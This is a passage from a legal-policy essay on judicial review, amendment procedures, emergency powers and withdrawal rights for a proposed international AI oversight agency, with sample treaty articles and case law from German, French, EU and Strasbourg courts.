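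The European Court of Human Rights dealt with a similar situation in *Bosphorus v Ireland* (2005). Ireland had seized an aircraft that a Turkish company had leased from Yugoslavia's national airline, because a European sanctions regulation required it to. The court presumes that a state respects human rights when it merely carries out its obligations to an international organisation, provided that the organisation offers equivalent, meaning comparable, protection. A company can rebut the presumption by showing that protection in its own case was manifestly deficient. If the AI agency offered no equivalent protection, Norway would have to justify a pause order in Strasbourg as its own decision.

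Within the EU, review can go further. In October 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its terrorism sanctions list, and the EU froze his assets. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him, even though the Security Council had ordered it, because he had received no reasons and no chance to answer. The Commission then sent Kadi a summary of the accusations and kept his assets frozen. The UN removed him from its list in 2012. In 2013 the court ruled that at least one of the stated reasons must have a solid factual basis, which judges must be able to check. An EU country therefore cannot protect a pause order from review merely because an international body requested it.

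Italy's Constitutional Court has refused to apply immunity when the victims had no alternative. The International Court of Justice had held in 2012 that Italy must respect Germany's immunity from claims over Nazi crimes. In Judgment 238/2014, the Italian court refused to apply that rule in Italy to war crimes and crimes against humanity. The case concerned a state's immunity and exceptionally grave crimes, so an Italian judge might well treat a claim over a leaked algorithm differently. But the agency's founders cannot assume that a favourable ruling from an international court would settle the matter in Italy.

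### A tribunal that can overrule the agency

An independent tribunal with power to annul the agency's acts would satisfy most of these requirements. The relevant articles could read:

> **Article 10.** (1) Any company or person directly affected by a measure under this treaty may challenge the agency's part in it before the Tribunal. A national court may refer the same question to the Tribunal.
>
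> (2) The Tribunal shall review facts and law. It may annul an act of the agency, order the agency to destroy copies of data, and award compensation.
>
> (3) The Tribunal's judges shall serve a single term of nine years. The agency shall have no part in their appointment, discipline or pay.
>
> (4) When a measure takes effect, the agency shall give the company its reasons. The company may see the file, except for material that the Tribunal agrees would reveal a source or a method of detection. The company shall receive a summary of that material.
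>
> (5) A challenge does not suspend a measure. The Tribunal may suspend it, and shall decide any request for suspension within 72 hours.
>
> **Article 11.** (1) Each state party shall compensate companies on its territory for trade secrets that the agency or its staff disclose without permission. The agency shall reimburse the state.
>
> (2) The Tribunal shall waive the immunity of the agency or its staff for any claim or prosecution outside the Tribunal's jurisdiction, unless the waiver would prevent the agency from doing its work.

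Under Article 10(1), a Norwegian court would decide whether Norwegian officials broke down the wrong door, and the Tribunal would decide whether the agency had good reason to suspect the site. Without that division, courts in different countries could interpret the threshold for suspicion differently. A referral to the Tribunal would take time, so the national court should be able to protect the company against national officials' mistakes in the meantime, but it should leave any suspension of the agency's decision to the Tribunal.

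The nine-year term copies that of the European Court of Human Rights, whose judges cannot stand for re-election. A judge who hopes for another term has a reason to please whoever decides on it. The Patent Office's board members serve renewable five-year terms, a length the German judges called the lower end of what is usual.

The Tribunal also needs engineers among its members, as the technical boards at the Patent Office have. Many disputes would depend on estimates, such as how much computation an operator performed, based on the electricity it used. Under Strasbourg case law, the parties must have a real chance to comment on expert evidence in a field that the judges do not know, especially if it is likely to decide the case. The company's engineers must therefore be able to examine the agency's calculation and offer their own.

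A full-time tribunal would be expensive when it might hear only a few cases a year. Part-time judges would cost less, but governments should not lend the Tribunal officials from their AI ministries. The Federal Constitutional Court has objected to civil servants who sit as judges for a time and then return to their old posts. Retired judges and university engineers would be safer choices.

### Giving reasons without revealing methods

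If the agency tells the Norwegian data centre that 40 days of nearly constant electricity use led to its detection, the next developer will vary its load or run other jobs at irregular intervals. One company's right to an explanation can therefore weaken verification at every other site. The agency also loses a source if the disclosed file shows that a chip dealer's employee gave it information.

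After the first Kadi ruling, the UN Security Council created an Ombudsperson in 2009 to examine requests for removal from what is now the ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions list. In *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, Malanjum (2024) reported that the office had accepted 111 petitions. Of the 102 completed cases, 71 succeeded and 31 failed. This 70 per cent success rate shows that an outsider who reads the evidence can change many results. It does not prove that the original listings were wrong, because the Ombudsperson considers only whether there is a sufficient basis for the listing now. The caseload has remained small, with only one more petition by the end of March 2025 (United Nations, 2025).

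Since June 2024, petitioners have received the Ombudsperson's full report, with only security-sensitive passages blacked out, instead of a summary. The Ombudsperson's office had made 22 standing agreements or arrangements with governments so that it could read secret evidence. An AI tribunal should negotiate similar arrangements before its first case, since intelligence services are unlikely to agree on terms during a 72-hour deadline.

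The office is a poor model in other respects. Malanjum complained that it still lacked full institutional autonomy. The two cases completed in the preceding six months took 13 and 14 months, and seven states had not answered his requests for information. The Ombudsperson can only recommend an outcome, although since 2011 a recommendation to remove someone takes effect unless the sanctions committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the case to the Security Council. In the 2013 Kadi judgment, the EU's Court of Justice found that the UN procedure did not guarantee effective judicial protection. The AI tribunal therefore needs the power to make binding decisions.

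Paragraph 4 of Article 10 does not require the agency to warn a company in advance. In 2008 the Court of Justice accepted that the EU could freeze Kadi's assets without notice, because a warning would have let him move the money. The same reasoning applies to evidence that an operator can erase in seconds. Once officials have secured it, the agency can tell the company that the site's electricity use did not match its declared jobs, while keeping the exact statistical test secret. A security-cleared lawyer could challenge the test on the company's behalf in a closed hearing. In a 2009 case about terrorism suspects in Britain, the European Court of Human Rights accepted such lawyers only if the suspect knew enough about the allegations to give them effective instructions.

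If an intelligence service refuses to show its report even to the Tribunal, the judges cannot rely on the report, and the agency must prove its suspicion with other evidence or withdraw. As with warrants, cases that rest on intelligence alone are the most likely to fail.

### Paying for leaked trade secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a Confidentiality Commission to handle disputes over secrets. The OPCW, which carries out the convention, says the commission helps maintain trust because verification is intrusive. But only states and the OPCW can bring disputes before it, so a chemical company has to persuade its government to act. The convention also exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches of confidentiality by its staff, although the Director-General may discipline the person responsible and, in serious cases, waive that person's immunity.

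According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024), the commission's members practise on invented cases to stay ready for a real one. No real dispute is publicly known to have reached it. This may be because the inspectors keep secrets well, or because the commission offers too little for anyone to use it. Its record therefore does not show how such a body would handle a claim for hundreds of millions of dollars.

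An AI company could plausibly make such a claim, because a competitor who obtains a copy of a model's files can use the model immediately. Under Article 11(1), the company would sue the state where the inspection took place, in a familiar court and without needing to overcome the agency's immunity. Similarly, the 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets companies sue the American government for certain harm caused by inspectors.

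Reimbursement is the weak point, because compensation for one large leak could cost more than the agency's annual budget. The OPCW, for comparison, spends less than €100 million a year. The parties to the treaty would have to guarantee the rest, perhaps in proportion to their normal contributions. They will probably insist on a cap, which would only partly cover the largest developers, whose cooperation the treaty needs most.

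The company must also show that the agency was the source of the leak, even though the company's own employees, national officials and possibly hackers had access to the same files. The agency could put a different hidden mark in each copy it takes and record everyone who opens it. If a leaked file carried the agency's mark, the agency would have to prove that someone else was responsible. These measures don't help when an inspector remembers an unusual training method and mentions it to a former colleague, which the company would rarely be able to prove. Limiting what inspectors see protects that kind of secret better, even if it makes violations harder to find.

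Article 11(2) covers claims that do not belong before the Tribunal, such as those over a traffic accident or an unpaid builder's bill, and crimes such as an inspector's sale of a stolen model. The European Court of Human Rights noted that the space agency's governing council had a duty to waive immunity whenever relying on it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the space agency. When the two programmers asked for a waiver in 1992, the council refused. An organisation that judges its own duty to waive immunity will rarely find that the duty applies, so the sample article gives the decision to the Tribunal.

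### When a complaint should halt an order

A complaint has suspensive effect if it puts the disputed order on hold until judges decide. In German administrative law, a complaint normally does this automatically, but an authority can order immediate enforcement in the public interest, and a court can then restore the hold. In the EU's courts, a complaint does not suspend the order automatically, but a judge may suspend it.

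The Norwegian example shows why the choice matters. The authority stops a 100-day training run on day 46, with 54 days left. Suppose the Tribunal can rule on a request to suspend the order in three days and give its final judgment in 60, much faster than the Ombudsperson's 13 or 14 months. At the rental price assumed earlier, $2.50 per chip per hour, the 11,700 idle chips cost about $700,000 a day.

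| Rule | During the case | If the order was justified | If the order was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic suspension | Training continues | The model is finished six days before the judgment | The company loses almost nothing |
| Suspension only by a judge | Training stops for at least three days | Training stays stopped unless the judge makes a mistake | About $2.1 million if the judge lifts the order after three days |
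| Immediate effect, damages later | Training stops for 60 days | Training stays stopped | About $42 million, which the company must recover afterwards |

If filing a complaint automatically suspended the agency's order, the agency's strongest power would be nearly useless. Any developer could file a weak complaint and finish the training run before the court ruled. A 1,600-chip cluster can complete a prohibited run in 7.3 days, so even a judgment within two weeks could come too late.

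Wrongly halting a training run is also easier to correct than wrongly letting it finish, because engineers can save the run and resume it later. Once a model is finished, someone can copy it, and no inspector can prove that every copy is gone. A two-month delay in a competitive market can be irreversible too, since customers and investors may have gone to the company's rivals, and the $42 million in the table leaves out such losses. That is a good reason to let a judge lift a doubtful order quickly, but a weaker reason to let every complaint suspend an order.

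A rule that only a judge can suspend a pause order would probably satisfy both the German and the Strasbourg tests. This is an inference, since neither court has ruled on a pause order from an international AI agency. The German minimum standard requires independent review and effective sanctions but does not mention automatic suspension, and German courts have long accepted an EU system without it. The European Court of Human Rights has required automatic suspension mainly where a person might otherwise face torture or death after deportation. Temporarily halting a company's computers is much less serious, and money can repair at least part of the harm.

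Letting orders take effect immediately, with later damages as the only remedy, is more doubtful. The European Space Agency's appeals board could sometimes award money instead of annulling a decision, and the European Court of Human Rights did not object. But that board dealt with staff disputes, whereas a wrong pause order could ruin a small developer before it received any compensation. German constitutional law also tries to prevent authorities from taking irreversible steps before a court has reviewed them. A treaty without interim review would invite a challenge to the law approving it, and its only advantage over Article 10(5) would be to prevent judges from occasionally suspending an order wrongly.

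Meeting the 72-hour deadline requires a judge and an engineer on call, and the company must have received enough of the reasons for the order to argue its case. If the Tribunal misses the deadline, the order should remain in force, because if it lapsed, developers could try to overwhelm the judges with requests. The agency could instead start paying the company's daily costs from the fourth day, with a right to recover the money if the order proves justified.

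## Parliamentary approval for a wider mandate

The sample treaty's Tribunal can stop the agency from exceeding its listed powers, but it cannot add powers when the list doesn't cover a new danger. The treaty therefore needs a way to change, because fixed thresholds become outdated and a later model may require a power that no negotiator thought of. Letting the agency or a council of ministers rewrite the treaty would be easiest, but the parliaments that ratified it would then have approved a text without knowing what it might become.

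### Treaties that grow after ratification

The most lenient German ruling on this problem concerns NATO. At its April 1999 summit in Washington, the alliance's leaders adopted a new strategic concept that included military operations in crises where nobody had attacked a member. The North Atlantic Treaty does not mention such operations. The German government did not ask the Bundestag to approve the concept, and the parliamentary group of the PDS, a small left-wing party, sued to defend parliament's rights.

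The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed the case in 2001. It held that the concept was not a new treaty, partly because its wording was too general to create obligations. A government may develop an existing alliance without another vote if it stays within what parliament approved. The court will find a breach only if the change infringes "essential structural decisions" of the treaty. The judges admitted that governments could gradually alter a treaty's content in this way. A commentary on the ruling, *Quo Vadis Democratic Control*, criticizes this reasoning more than the result. In 2007 the court rejected a similar complaint about the deployment in Afghanistan.

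An AI agency could not count on the leniency the judges showed in the NATO case. They pointed out that the Bundestag votes on every deployment of German troops, and that NATO's new strategic concept obliged no member to join a crisis operation. An agency's order to suspend a training run in Germany would take effect without a Bundestag vote.

The court was stricter about the Lisbon Treaty, which contains several shortcuts for changing the EU's rules. Under the broadest, the general bridging clause, the heads of government can replace unanimous voting with majority voting in most fields if they all agree, but any national parliament can block the change within six months. The Federal Constitutional Court found these safeguards insufficient in its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009). It doubted that ministers always realise how much influence they lose when they give up a veto for future cases.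 It also held that a right to object could not adequately replace ratification, so Germany's representative could agree only after parliament had passed a law.

For bridging clauses that cover only specified fields, the court accepted a vote of the Bundestag (and sometimes of the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments) instead of a law. But parliament must actually vote, because its silence cannot count as approval under the constitution.

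The judgment barred Germany from ratifying the Lisbon Treaty until a statute secured these rights. Parliament passed the Responsibility for Integration Act (*Integrationsverantwortungsgesetz*), and Germany ratified the treaty on 25 September 2009, less than three months after the judgment. Under the act's English text, the German representative must reject a change under the bridging clauses unless parliament has approved it. The representative may not abstain instead, because an abstention does not prevent a unanimous decision in the EU. The act does not apply to organisations outside the EU, but the Bundestag could pass a similar one together with the law approving the AI treaty.

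In France, the Constitutional Council had raised the same objection five years earlier, when it reviewed the treaty that would have given the EU a constitution. Its decision 2004-505 DC required France to amend its constitution before accepting bridging clauses in matters inherent to national sovereignty. A later switch to majority voting would need no French act of ratification or approval, so nobody could bring it before the Constitutional Council. A veto for national parliaments did not solve this problem, and the French parliament could not use the veto until a constitutional amendment allowed it to.

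The French judges accepted a different shortcut in the same treaty, which let governments rewrite the rules on the EU's internal policies by unanimous decision. Each change then needed approval under every member's constitutional rules, which in France meant a law. An AI treaty should follow that wording by giving states the right to object to or approve changes and leaving each constitution to determine how parliament takes part.

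### Committees that rewrite annexes

CETA, the trade agreement that Canada and the EU signed in October 2016, is closer to an AI agency because its Joint Committee can amend the protocols and annexes, which make up most of the agreement. The committee consists of representatives of Canada and the EU.

When opponents asked for an injunction, the Federal Constitutional Court (2016) noted that Germany has no seat on the committee. The committee needs the agreement of both sides, but the other EU governments could outvote Germany when they settled the EU's position. The judges still let the government agree to provisional application, under which parts of a treaty apply before every party has ratified. As safeguards, they suggested requiring the EU governments to agree unanimously before an annex changes and giving Germany a right to end the provisional application.

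The EU governments then declared that they would settle their positions on the committee's decisions by common accord. In its final ruling on the complaints, the Federal Constitutional Court (2022) called it "doubtful" whether the committee's decisions would meet the constitution's democratic standards. The court left the question open because, while CETA applied only provisionally, the committee could not decide anything without Germany's consent.

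A committee that can rewrite annexes may therefore be constitutional in Germany even without a German veto, but nobody can be sure. The AI agency's founders could avoid the question by requiring Germany's consent to every change. They could also limit changes so narrowly that the Bundestag knows in advance what the agency might do, as the court's reasoning on monetary union allows. Since a veto over every change would slow the agency greatly, it makes sense to set strict limits for changes to numbers and require consent for all other changes.

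### Three levels of change

The sample treaty could divide changes into three levels. Annex A lists what states must declare, and Annex B would list the dangerous capabilities and the tests for them.

> **Article 12.** (1) The agency may change the threshold in Annex C on 30 days' notice. The threshold may not rise above 10²⁶ FLOP, fall below 10²⁴ FLOP, or fall by more than a factor of six in any year.
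>
> (2) The agency may propose a change to the lists in Annexes A and B. If the council of states recommends the change within 30 days, it takes effect 120 days later, except for a state party that objects in the first 90 days.
>
> (3) Any other change to this treaty, including an agreed interpretation that adds a power, binds a state party only once that state has ratified it.

| Level | What can change | Who decides | Time | Which court might object |
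|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | The threshold, within fixed limits | The agency | 30 days | The German or Danish courts, if the limits are too wide for a parliament to foresee the result |
| Two | Lists of declarations, capabilities and tests | The council of states, with an exception for any state that objects | Up to five months | The German court, if parliament's silence counts as consent; the French Constitutional Council before ratification, if a list could create a new power |
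| Three | Powers, limits and everything else | Each state, by ratification | Often two years or more | Any court or committee that could review the original treaty |

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, already treats changing numbers differently from adding new subjects. Its parties can tighten the timetable for phasing out a listed chemical through a decision that binds them all, taken by a two-thirds majority if necessary. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment that states must ratify.

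At level one, which covers numbers, the agency needs freedom within a range because no schedule can predict algorithmic progress accurately. At the fastest rate the article allows, the threshold would reach its lower limit in under three years. If the agency lowered it by a factor of three each year, it would take a little over four. Any further reduction would require ratification, so governments would have to start negotiating the next range soon after the treaty took effect.

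A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP would postpone that problem, but parliaments would be approving a much broader power. A developer willing to wait 100 days needs about 117 H100 chips to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 12 to reach 10²³. Few parliaments intending to regulate a handful of AI companies would knowingly give an agency authority over every firm with a dozen chips. The broader power would also be harder to defend in Denmark, where the law must define the limits of the powers it transfers.

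The agency must also decide how to treat training runs already under way when the threshold changes. The old threshold could continue to apply to them for 100 days after the change. Without a time limit, a developer could start a small run before the change and keep extending it under the old threshold.

The second level, which covers lists, is modelled on Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the convention's timetable is slower. The convention's Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation on a proposed change to the lists of chemicals. If it recommends adoption and no party objects within the next 90 days, the change passes. It normally takes effect 180 days after the parties receive notice, so the whole process can take about a year. A single objection sends the proposal to the conference of all parties, which can adopt it by a two-thirds vote. That happened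 with the Novichok agents, whose listing took effect about 20 months after three states proposed it in October 2018.

The parties to the convention cannot change its rules on challenge inspections in this way and must use a formal amendment instead. This requirement is a good precedent for keeping the AI agency's inspection powers at level three.

The sample Article 12(2) departs from the convention in one respect: an objection exempts only the state that makes it. Otherwise the conference could outvote Germany, which the CETA rulings make risky. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations give states the same right to object, and the United States used it in July 2025 to reject a set of amendments. The drawback is that different states could end up with different rules. If one state refused to add a new type of chip to its declarations, developers there could build a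 cluster of those chips without appearing in the agency's records.

German law could reconcile the 90-day deadline with the rule on parliamentary silence through a statute ordering the government to object unless the Bundestag had voted for the change. Other states would still treat Germany's silence as acceptance, but if the Bundestag did nothing, the government would have to object. The court might not require this arrangement, because the 2009 ruling concerned the surrender of vetoes, and a longer list of declarations gives up much less. Even so, the statute would guard against an adverse ruling and has few drawbacks. The main one is that a useful change could fail to apply in Germany because parliament was in recess, though the government could ask for a vote as soon as the agency made its proposal, which would give the Bundestag up to four months.

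Adding an item to a list can also give the agency a new power. If the council added "all conversations between users and models" to Annex A, the agency would formally receive just one more declaration, but it would become a surveillance body. Annex A should therefore name the permitted categories, such as chips, electricity and training runs. If a state claims that a proposal belongs at level three, the Tribunal should rule on the claim before the change takes effect.

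National courts could still disagree with the Tribunal. Under the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 13 February 2020* (2020), German voters have a right to have the state follow the constitution's procedure whenever it transfers powers in the EU context. If the AI treaty were closely tied to the EU, any German voter could probably use that right to challenge a transfer of powers disguised as a technical update.

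**Level three: powers.** Article 12(3) mentions agreed interpretations because of the NATO case. Without those words, governments could announce at a summit that "training run" now includes the everyday use of a finished model, and the German court might treat the announcement as a permissible development of the treaty.

In 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court allowed Germany to join the eurozone's rescue fund only if Germany's liability could not exceed about €190 billion without its consent. The AI treaty should likewise cap each state's contribution, including its share of any compensation for leaked trade secrets, and require ratification to raise the cap.

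### How long ratification takes

CETA shows how slow the third level could be. Denmark ratified it on 1 June 2017, seven months after signature, but Germany took nearly seven years, ratifying on 9 August 2023, according to *Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA)* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Seventeen of the 27 EU states had ratified it by 31 August 2025, according to *Ratifying the Canada–European Union Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement* (2025), published in HillNotes by Canada's Library of Parliament. The other ten included France, Italy, Ireland and Poland.

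The number of ratifications a treaty requires can greatly affect when it comes fully into force. Based on the ratification dates in HillNotes, CETA would have come fully into force in 2020 if it had required ratification by only half of the EU states. If it had required two-thirds, or 18 states, it would still not have been fully in force almost nine years after signature, when 17 had ratified.

Much of CETA has applied provisionally since September 2017, so the delay has cost traders less than these figures suggest. But provisional application also weakens parliaments, because it continued despite votes against CETA in Cyprus and France. Cyprus's parliament rejected the agreement in July 2020, but nobody officially notified the EU of the vote, according to the Veblen Institute's *EU Canada summit CETA on the agenda*. In France, the National Assembly approved the agreement in 2019 and the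 Senate rejected it in March 2024. By August 2025 the bill had still not returned to the Assembly, according to HillNotes.

Provisional application would help an AI agency much less than it helped CETA. The EU could apply most of CETA early because its members had given it powers over trade long before. No state has yet given anyone the power to suspend a training run on an international body's behalf. If a new power counted as a transfer of sovereign powers under the German constitution, the government would need the law required for ratification before it could apply that power provisionally.

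CETA is a slow case, but not the only one. In October 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase down a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. That amendment needed only 20 ratifications and took effect in January 2019, about 26 months later. An amendment on the protection of nuclear material, agreed in July 2005, needed ratification by two-thirds of the parties and took effect in May 2016, almost 11 years later.

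The Council of Europe's convention on AI gives some idea of how long negotiations alone can take. According to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study by a Berlin research institute first published in November 2025, the process began in spring 2022 and the convention opened for signature in September 2024. Parliaments therefore had no final text to vote on for more than two years, even though the drafters had made concessions on private companies and national security. The convention takes effect at least three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The EU can be one of the five. More than a year after the convention opened for signature, GPPi still said its value depended on whether countries outside Europe would ratify it. An agency with inspectors would require much more of states, so its founders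 should not expect to agree on new powers any faster.

Kroet (2026) reported in *Faster trade-deal ratification gets EU member states’ support, Šefčovič says* that the EU's trade commissioner wants to cut the process for trade deals to one year after signature, with broad support from all 27 states. Even a year would be long by the standards of AI development. A quantity that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in 24 months, and one that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold.

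| Time until a change takes effect | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month (level one) | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 5 months (level two) | 2.4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 12 months (the chemical lists, or the EU's target) | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 24 months (a fairly quick ratification) | 64-fold | 11-fold |

The two rates are close to published estimates of how fast AI systems are learning to handle longer tasks. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Britain's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling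 time of 4.2 months for tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time.

The table suggests that the models in use when a new power takes effect may differ greatly from those the negotiators had in mind. If a model could handle one-hour tasks when governments signed an amendment, the faster rate would predict 64-hour tasks two years later. The trend may not last, though, and METR warned in May 2026 that its present tasks cannot reliably measure lengths above 16 hours. A 64-fold increase in task length also would not make a treaty 64 times less safe. METR's tasks come mostly from software work and are easier to score than most real projects, and a model that fails half the time may be useless for some purposes and dangerous for others.

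### Emergency powers that lapse

Suppose that testers discover that a model already in use at hundreds of companies can design a pathogen and guide a novice through making it. The agency can suspend training runs under Article 6, but it has no power over finished models, and ratifying one could take years. The treaty could give the agency a temporary power for such cases:

> **Article 13.** (1) If a model or training run poses an imminent danger of mass killing or of escape from human control, the council of states may, by a two-thirds vote and for no more than 90 days:
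> (a) lower the threshold in Annex C below its limit;
> (b) extend the agency's suspension power to the use of a finished model.
>
> (2) The decision lapses in each state party after 90 days unless that state has confirmed it with its parliament's approval. The council may not repeat it on the same facts.

The two measures form a closed list. A clause that allowed "all necessary measures" would let the council set the limits of its own powers, and the German and Danish courts would probably reject it even if the measures expired quickly. Scher and colleagues' draft also allows urgent temporary changes, but it gives parliaments no role in confirming them.

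The democratic objection is that temporary powers often last. After the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, France declared a state of emergency, which parliament extended six times. By the time it ended two years later, parliament had moved several of the emergency measures into ordinary law. A parliament is unlikely to refuse when it has to vote during a crisis, with secret evidence that most members cannot read. Some effects also outlast the power. At the rental price assumed earlier, stopping 11,700 chips for 90 days costs about $63 million, and a small developer could be bankrupt before any parliament votes.

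Defenders can reply that parliaments would have approved the emergency power, with its limits and expiry date, when they ratified the treaty. The French Constitutional Council could review the power at that point, so it would not escape review as the bridging clauses did. Parliamentary inaction would also end a measure under Article 13, whereas it allowed a change to go ahead under a bridging clause. This fits the German rule that silence may not count as approval.

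Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that, when danger is imminent, the government may even send troops abroad without waiting for the Bundestag's approval. The government must then seek approval promptly and bring the troops home if the Bundestag refuses. The court confirmed this in 2015, in a case about the evacuation of civilians from Libya.

The German government itself decides on an emergency deployment and answers to the Bundestag for it, whereas a two-thirds vote in the agency's council could impose a measure that the German government opposed. To be constitutionally safe in Germany and France, the treaty would probably have to let a government opt out publicly within, say, 48 hours. A government protecting its own company would use that right, but it could also refuse to let inspectors in, so the agency would lose less than it seems. Among willing states, the article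 would still save weeks of negotiation over what to stop and on what terms.

Each parliament's vote must decide only whether the measure continues in its own state. If the measure needed approval from all of 30 parliaments, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of approving it in time, it would have only about a 4 per cent chance of surviving. The 90 per cent figure is illustrative, but the chance would be poor at any realistic value. Separate votes avoid this problem, but companies could then move their work to rented computers in a country where the measure had lapsed.

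Ninety days is also short compared with the time a permanent solution would take. A developer whose run the council had stopped could save its work, wait for the measure to lapse and continue. The emergency power therefore helps only if governments use the 90 days to prepare national laws against the danger. They can pass such laws much faster than they can ratify a treaty amendment. Germany, for example, took less than three months to repair its legislation on the Lisbon Treaty.

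## The right to leave

In October 2005 the French Constitutional Council reviewed two treaties that abolish the death penalty. It approved the stricter treaty but required a constitutional amendment for the milder one, because the milder one didn't allow France to withdraw. An AI treaty without an exit clause would probably meet the same objection in France and a similar one in Germany. But an exit clause would let a state give notice, wait out the notice period, and then train a model that the treaty prohibits.

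### Two treaties against the death penalty

The stricter treaty, Protocol 13 to the European Convention on Human Rights, bans the death penalty in all circumstances. The other, a 1989 UN protocol, lets a state keep it for the most serious military crimes committed in wartime. Neither contradicted a clause of the French constitution or threatened the rights it guarantees, so the judges asked only whether joining either one would infringe the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty.

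Badinter (2007), in *Projet de loi constitutionnelle relatif à l'interdiction de la peine de mort*, reprints the French Constitutional Council's decision 2005-524/525 DC, on two protocols abolishing the death penalty. It holds that France infringes the essential conditions for exercising national sovereignty if it binds itself irrevocably in a field inherent to that sovereignty. France could leave Protocol 13 to the European Convention on Human Rights, because the Convention lets a state withdraw on six months' notice once it has been a party for five years. The UN protocol had no withdrawal clause, so it would have bound France even if an exceptional danger threatened the nation's existence.

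In 1985 the Council approved an earlier protocol against the death penalty because France could withdraw from it and because it contained a wartime exception. Protocol 13 has no such exception, but the Council still approved it, so the right to withdraw was enough.

Negotiators cannot safely leave the treaty silent on withdrawal. Under the general law of treaties, a state may withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. As Badinter explains, the UN's Human Rights Committee ruled out withdrawal from the UN protocol in 1997 because the protocol's drafters had deliberately omitted a withdrawal clause. France also could not have invoked its sovereignty to leave, since its constitution obliges it to honor its treaties.

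The Conseil d'État, which advises the French government on legal questions, had also called for an amendment in July 2004, according to a justice minister's reply published by the Assemblée nationale. Parliament added a general rule to the constitution, Article 66-1, under which no one may be sentenced to death, though it could have written an exception for this one protocol instead. The article has been in the constitution since 24 February 2007, according to the Assemblée nationale. Few governments would want to write a training threshold into their constitutions.

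German judges have also relied on the possibility of leaving. In the Maastricht case of 1993, they called the member states "masters of the treaties", who could end their membership by a "contrary act", according to German History in Documents and Images' *Constitutional Reservations against Maastricht Dismissed* (1993). Many readers took this to mean that a state could leave on its own, although the phrase could also mean that all the member states must act together.

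In its Lisbon judgment, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that steps towards integration "must in principle be revocable" and that neither the other member states nor the EU may prevent Germany from leaving. It noted with approval that a state can leave the EU against the others' will, without giving reasons, and after two years at most if the two sides cannot agree on terms. The court also applied its view that states remain masters of the treaties to "other supranational organisations", so an AI agency with transferred powers would very likely have to let states leave too.

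### What the withdrawal clauses say

Arms-control treaties usually include a right to withdraw. The table compares this right in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has barred most states from acquiring nuclear weapons since 1970, with those in the Chemical Weapons Convention and the draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues.

| | NPT, Art X | Chemical Weapons Convention, Art XVI | Draft AI agreement, Art XV |
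|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for leaving | "Extraordinary events" that, as the state itself decides, have jeopardised its supreme interests | The same | The same |
| Notice | Three months | 90 days | 12 months |
| Who receives it | All parties and the UN Security Council | All parties, the convention's Executive Council, the depositary and the Security Council | The technical body |
| Statement of reasons | Required | Required | Not mentioned |
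| Duties linked to leaving | None stated | Other international law still applies, especially the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons | The state removes or disables its chip clusters before it leaves; other states may use force against it afterwards |

Because of the words "if it decides", the required ground for leaving hardly restricts a state. *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Kirgis, 2003) points out that the NPT lets each state judge the events for itself. International law may require good faith, but the treaty assigns nobody to check for it. An AI treaty could therefore drop the condition with little loss. That would also help a government that had to leave because its constitutional court had struck down the law approving the treaty, since it would not have to present its own court's ruling as a threat to its supreme interests.

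The wording on notice matters more. The NPT says that a state "shall give notice" three months in advance. Kirgis reads this as a promise, not a condition of withdrawal, so a state that breaks it might still leave at once and owe at most compensation. Scher and colleagues use the same wording, so their 12-month notice period could be much shorter in practice. The EU's withdrawal article avoids this problem because the treaties stop applying to the departing state a fixed time after it gives notice.

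A state that leaves the Chemical Weapons Convention may start making chemical weapons again, but the 1925 Geneva Protocol still forbids it from using them in war. AI has no older treaty of this kind, so any duty meant to survive a state's exit has to be in the AI treaty itself.

### North Korea's one-day notice

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and accepted inspections in 1992. A year later, the International Atomic Energy Agency wanted to inspect sites that North Korea had not declared. North Korea refused and gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993. According to Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), it cited a threatening military exercise and a lack of objectivity among the inspectors. In June, after talks with the United States, it halted the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

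North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day. It argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had already served all but one day of the required three months in 1993.

This was arguably correct if North Korea had only suspended its first notice, because the period could then resume where it had stopped. If North Korea had cancelled the notice, a new one should have started a new period. Two articles that Bunn co-wrote describe the notice differently. His article with Timerbaev says North Korea "retracted" it, while *NPT Withdrawal*, written with Rhinelander, calls it suspended. Bunn and Rhinelander add that the three months were meant to give the Security Council time to deal with a dangerous withdrawal, and that in 2003 it had only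 one day.

In April 2003, after three months had passed, Japan still considered North Korea bound by the NPT because North Korea had not followed the proper withdrawal procedure, VOA reported. The dispute did little to restrain North Korea. Its inspection agreement was to last only as long as it belonged to the NPT, so by its own account the inspectors lost their legal rights when it left the treaty.

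When North Korea announced its withdrawal from the global nuclear arms treaty in January 2003, it said it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003). It tested one in October 2006.

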